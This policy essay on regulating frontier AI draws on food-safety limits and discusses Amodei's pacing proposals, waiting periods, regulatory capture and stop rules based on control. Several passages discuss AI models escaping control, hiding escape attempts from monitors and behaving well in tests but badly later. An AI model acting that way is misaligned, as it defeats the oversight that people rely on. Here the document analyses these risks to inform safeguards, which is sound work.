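In August 2024 FSIS proposed a *Salmonella* limit that would have avoided the legal problem in *Supreme Beef* by treating some contaminated raw poultry as unfit for sale, whether or not the bacteria arrived with the raw material. The limit would have covered chicken carcasses, chicken parts, ground chicken and ground turkey. A product would have failed if it had at least 10 *Salmonella* cells per gram or millilitre and contained any of the three types that FSIS considered most dangerous for that kind of bird.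 FSIS withdrew the proposal in April 2025, after receiving more than 7,000 comments.

The proposal would have used a fixed category, a list of dangerous bacteria, to decide which results were bad enough. The list could have gone out of date as new types spread. But inspectors would have used it to look for harms, and a plant with none of the listed bacteria would still have had to make a plan.

The two episodes suggest that a law should give an AI regulator explicit authority over results. Otherwise a company that adapts another developer's open-weight model could blame the original model for the adapted version's bad behaviour, much as Supreme Beef blamed its trimmings. With that authority, the regulator could apply a limit to whoever offers the model to users, wherever the fault began.

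### Which AI outputs a limit could cover

A regulator could measure how well particular safeguards work, even though nobody can measure how many catastrophes a model causes per year. The juice rule's pathogen requirement was similarly based on a treatment's effect on bacteria rather than a count of illnesses.

| Safeguard | What a regulator could measure | What the measurement could miss |
|---|---|---|
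| Monitoring | Share of staged escape attempts that it catches | Attempts that a model deliberately hides |
| Emergency stop | Time from the first alert until every copy has stopped | Damage done before the alert |
| Misuse filters | Share of known dangerous requests that get through | Requests of a kind that no tester thought of |
| Containment | Unapproved connections to outside networks | Connections that leave no record |

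The emergency stop is the easiest to regulate this way, because a stopwatch works equally well for any model. Whether a model needs a misuse filter, however, depends on its capability. A weak model doesn't need a filter for questions about pathogens, so someone has to decide which models are capable enough to need one.

An AI regulator would also need to act faster than FSIS did. Almost a year passed between Supreme Beef's first tests and the decision to suspend inspection. In that time, a frontier developer might have replaced its model between tests, so three failures would involve three different systems.

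### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline of possible frontier AI legislation on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers need to slow down enough to work safely. He wants laws to cover five things:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
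- outside evaluators who work inside the companies
- a speed limit on AI that improves AI
- pacing of the frontier as a whole

*AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes proposals under which government agencies, or private testers they license, would check models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block an internal training run as well as a release, which Parekh considers the most far-reaching part. Officials would have to follow a defined administrative process. Parekh thinks the proposals together come close to a licence to train.

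They also bring capability categories back. In September Amodei considered either limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research or blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second because it rewards companies for making models safer. This is milder than a ban, since a developer could cross a threshold and continue if its safeguards were good enough. But the agency would still have to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, and would face the same difficulties Anthropic has had in applying its own.

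### How much a waiting period achieves

The speed limit is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human guidance. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company might lengthen this period over time.

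Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about 126 days, and a 14-day wait by about 37. They used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposal wouldn't provide that much time.

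A wait could be more useful as time for an inspection. Let *p* be the chance that the new model is dangerous, *q* the chance that testers discover the danger during the wait, *L* the loss they would prevent, and *w* the cost of waiting. Ignoring any profit from a model that the company then has to hold back, the wait is worthwhile when:

p × q × L > w

If *w* is $200 million, *L* is $2 trillion and *q* is 50%, waiting is worthwhile when the model has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of being dangerous. If nobody tests the model, *q* is zero and waiting only causes delay. METR's last review at Anthropic took about eleven weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow a review about as thorough, while 14 days would allow little more than checking the company's existing tests.

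A waiting period needs a trigger, though it doesn't require anyone to measure danger. Anthropic's version applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and Anthropic decides which models those are.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to suit themselves instead of the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan an example of regulatory capture (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). In September, Sacks had already dismissed the alarm about AI as a political ploy by the major companies (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). He also argued that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026).

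The second argument is partly right. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has just delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can delay like that only a few times on its own before it loses its lead to a less careful developer.

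Only part of the plan looks like regulatory capture. Testing and resident evaluators have large fixed costs, which would favor large developers. At $50 million a year, they would take up 0.25% of revenue for a developer with sales of $20 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $500 million. The waiting period and the blocking power would hurt the leading developers most, because both apply first to whoever has the strongest model.

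Amodei doesn't ask for immunity from lawsuits or from stricter state laws, which a company seeking protection would also want. He writes that complying with AI legislation shouldn't shield companies from liability, and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). However, an earlier federal bill that Anthropic drafted, which leaked in the autumn, would have overridden a lot of state law. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*) judged that draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing" for that reason.

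Capture is a real risk, but it is mainly a reason for someone other than the developers to write the standards. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) argues from the left that the government should regulate AI without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Rival plans for stopping a model

Under ARI's blueprint, a federal regulator would examine whether each developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private firms might eventually do some of the compliance checks, but the government would always judge the frameworks themselves. Every framework would also have to state the conditions for stopping development or deployment. If the developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to halt until they settled it.

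Senior officials could order an immediate halt in response to dangers the standards didn't anticipate. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These conditions limit abuse, but the evidence could be hard to produce before anything has gone wrong. The EPA has a similar power over chemical sites and had used it only once for a reactive hazard by 2002.

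The blueprint also uses fixed categories. It covers developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator is supposed to move to a capability-based definition eventually. The blueprint's stop conditions depend on how models behave or perform in tests, so they can differ between developers.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day as Amodei. They proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as they proved that their safeguards worked. According to Parekh, the essay gives the government no role and proposes no enforcement. Without either, a developer could decide for itself when it had enough proof to raise the limits.

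### Blocking releases without stated criteria

A government could avoid categories by deciding case by case. ARI claims that the Trump administration already does this and is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI describes two cases, the June 2026 limits on Anthropic's Mythos-class models and the request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6.

Two cases in one month don't establish a regular system of blocking, and the second was a request. The first is also less clear than it sounds, because Anthropic had itself restricted its first Mythos model in April over the model's hacking ability, and on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with extra safeguards. ARI's account does make it plausible that officials influenced the timing and terms of some releases. Amodei's request for a defined process, to prevent what he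 considers arbitrary and secretive decisions, suggests that at least one developer has a similar worry.

This kind of discretion lets officials respond to a new danger within days, and it leaves no threshold to go out of date. But a developer can't plan to meet criteria that it doesn't know. It also has no formal order to appeal if officials only make a request, and officials could be harsher on companies they dislike. Published criteria would reduce these problems, but criteria for when a model is too dangerous to release would probably amount to a capability category.

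### Harm that can't be undone

The strongest objection to relying on planning duties is that they depend on firms correcting their plans after something goes wrong. A meat plant that misses a limit, for example, finds the cause and improves its plan. This can't help if the first failure is irreversible, such as a model copying itself beyond anyone's control or helping someone release a pandemic virus. On this view, the law should set a limit before the firm does any analysis, because a firm that misjudged the danger couldn't undo the harm.

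In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver has to stop, because slowing down isn't enough when nobody knows where the edge is. With a fixed limit, nobody needs to estimate how close the danger is. A fixed limit also removes the temptation to underestimate risk, which German banks apparently gave in to when their own models determined how much capital they needed.

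This is a good argument for a limit, but a weaker one for a capability threshold. A legislature can set a capability threshold in advance, but somebody still has to test whether a model has crossed it, and a wrong test could be as disastrous as a wrong hazard analysis. Only a cap on something simple, such as training compute, would work without any analysis of the model. Such a cap would stop many harmless models, which may be acceptable if the potential harm is bad enough, but it could also miss a small dangerous model and so fail to prevent that harm.

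### Tying the limit to control

The best reply to the objection is that some limits must be fixed in advance, but they can be based on how well the developer controls its models. A law could require a developer to stop when it loses control of a model, or to show that it has control before proceeding.

The first version resembles what OpenAI did in September, when it paused training after an agent reached the internet. It works if small failures come before large ones and someone notices them. Suppose each loss of control has a chance *s* of being irreversible, and staff notice a share *n* of the others. The chance that they notice a warning before the irreversible event is:

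(1 − s)n / (s + (1 − s)n)

| Chance that a loss of control is irreversible | Staff notice 40% of the others | Staff notice 5% of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 78% | 31% |

A rule of stopping at the first sign of trouble could work well for today's weaker agents. A more capable model would probably do more damage if it escaped and be better at hiding smaller escapes, so the warning would become less reliable as the potential damage grew. The rule would also penalize developers for finding and reporting failures, since they would have to stop while developers that didn't look could carry on.

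Requiring evidence of control in advance is safer, since work stops if the evidence is lacking. A developer could be required to show that it can catch a set share of escape attempts staged by the regulator, halt every copy of a model within a set time, and protect the weights against theft. ARI's blueprint suggests other conditions, such as whether people can intervene before an AI system's work feeds into further research, and whether they have time to check it properly. However, it would use them for reports to the government, not to decide when work must stop. These conditions can get harder to meet automatically as models improve, for example if a developer has to use its strongest model to attack its own containment.

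A capable model might behave well during tests and badly later, so the evidence that it is safe can never be complete. How much control a model needs also depends on what it could do if it escaped. Regulators could avoid judging that directly by basing a rule on what the developer connects the model to, such as the internet, the company's source code or thousands of other agents. The developer knows these facts in advance, and an inspector can check them.

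Evidence of control is much less informative about the risk of misuse. A model that does what its user asks is under control but could still help the user make a weapon. The developer can show that its filters block such requests, but the law has to specify which models need filters, and that depends on the models' capabilities in biology or chemistry.

Publishing a model's weights raises a more extreme form of the same problem, because the developer permanently gives up control. A rule based only on control would forbid every open-weight release, including harmless ones. To allow those, a law would need to set a capability limit for publication and require independent testing before release.
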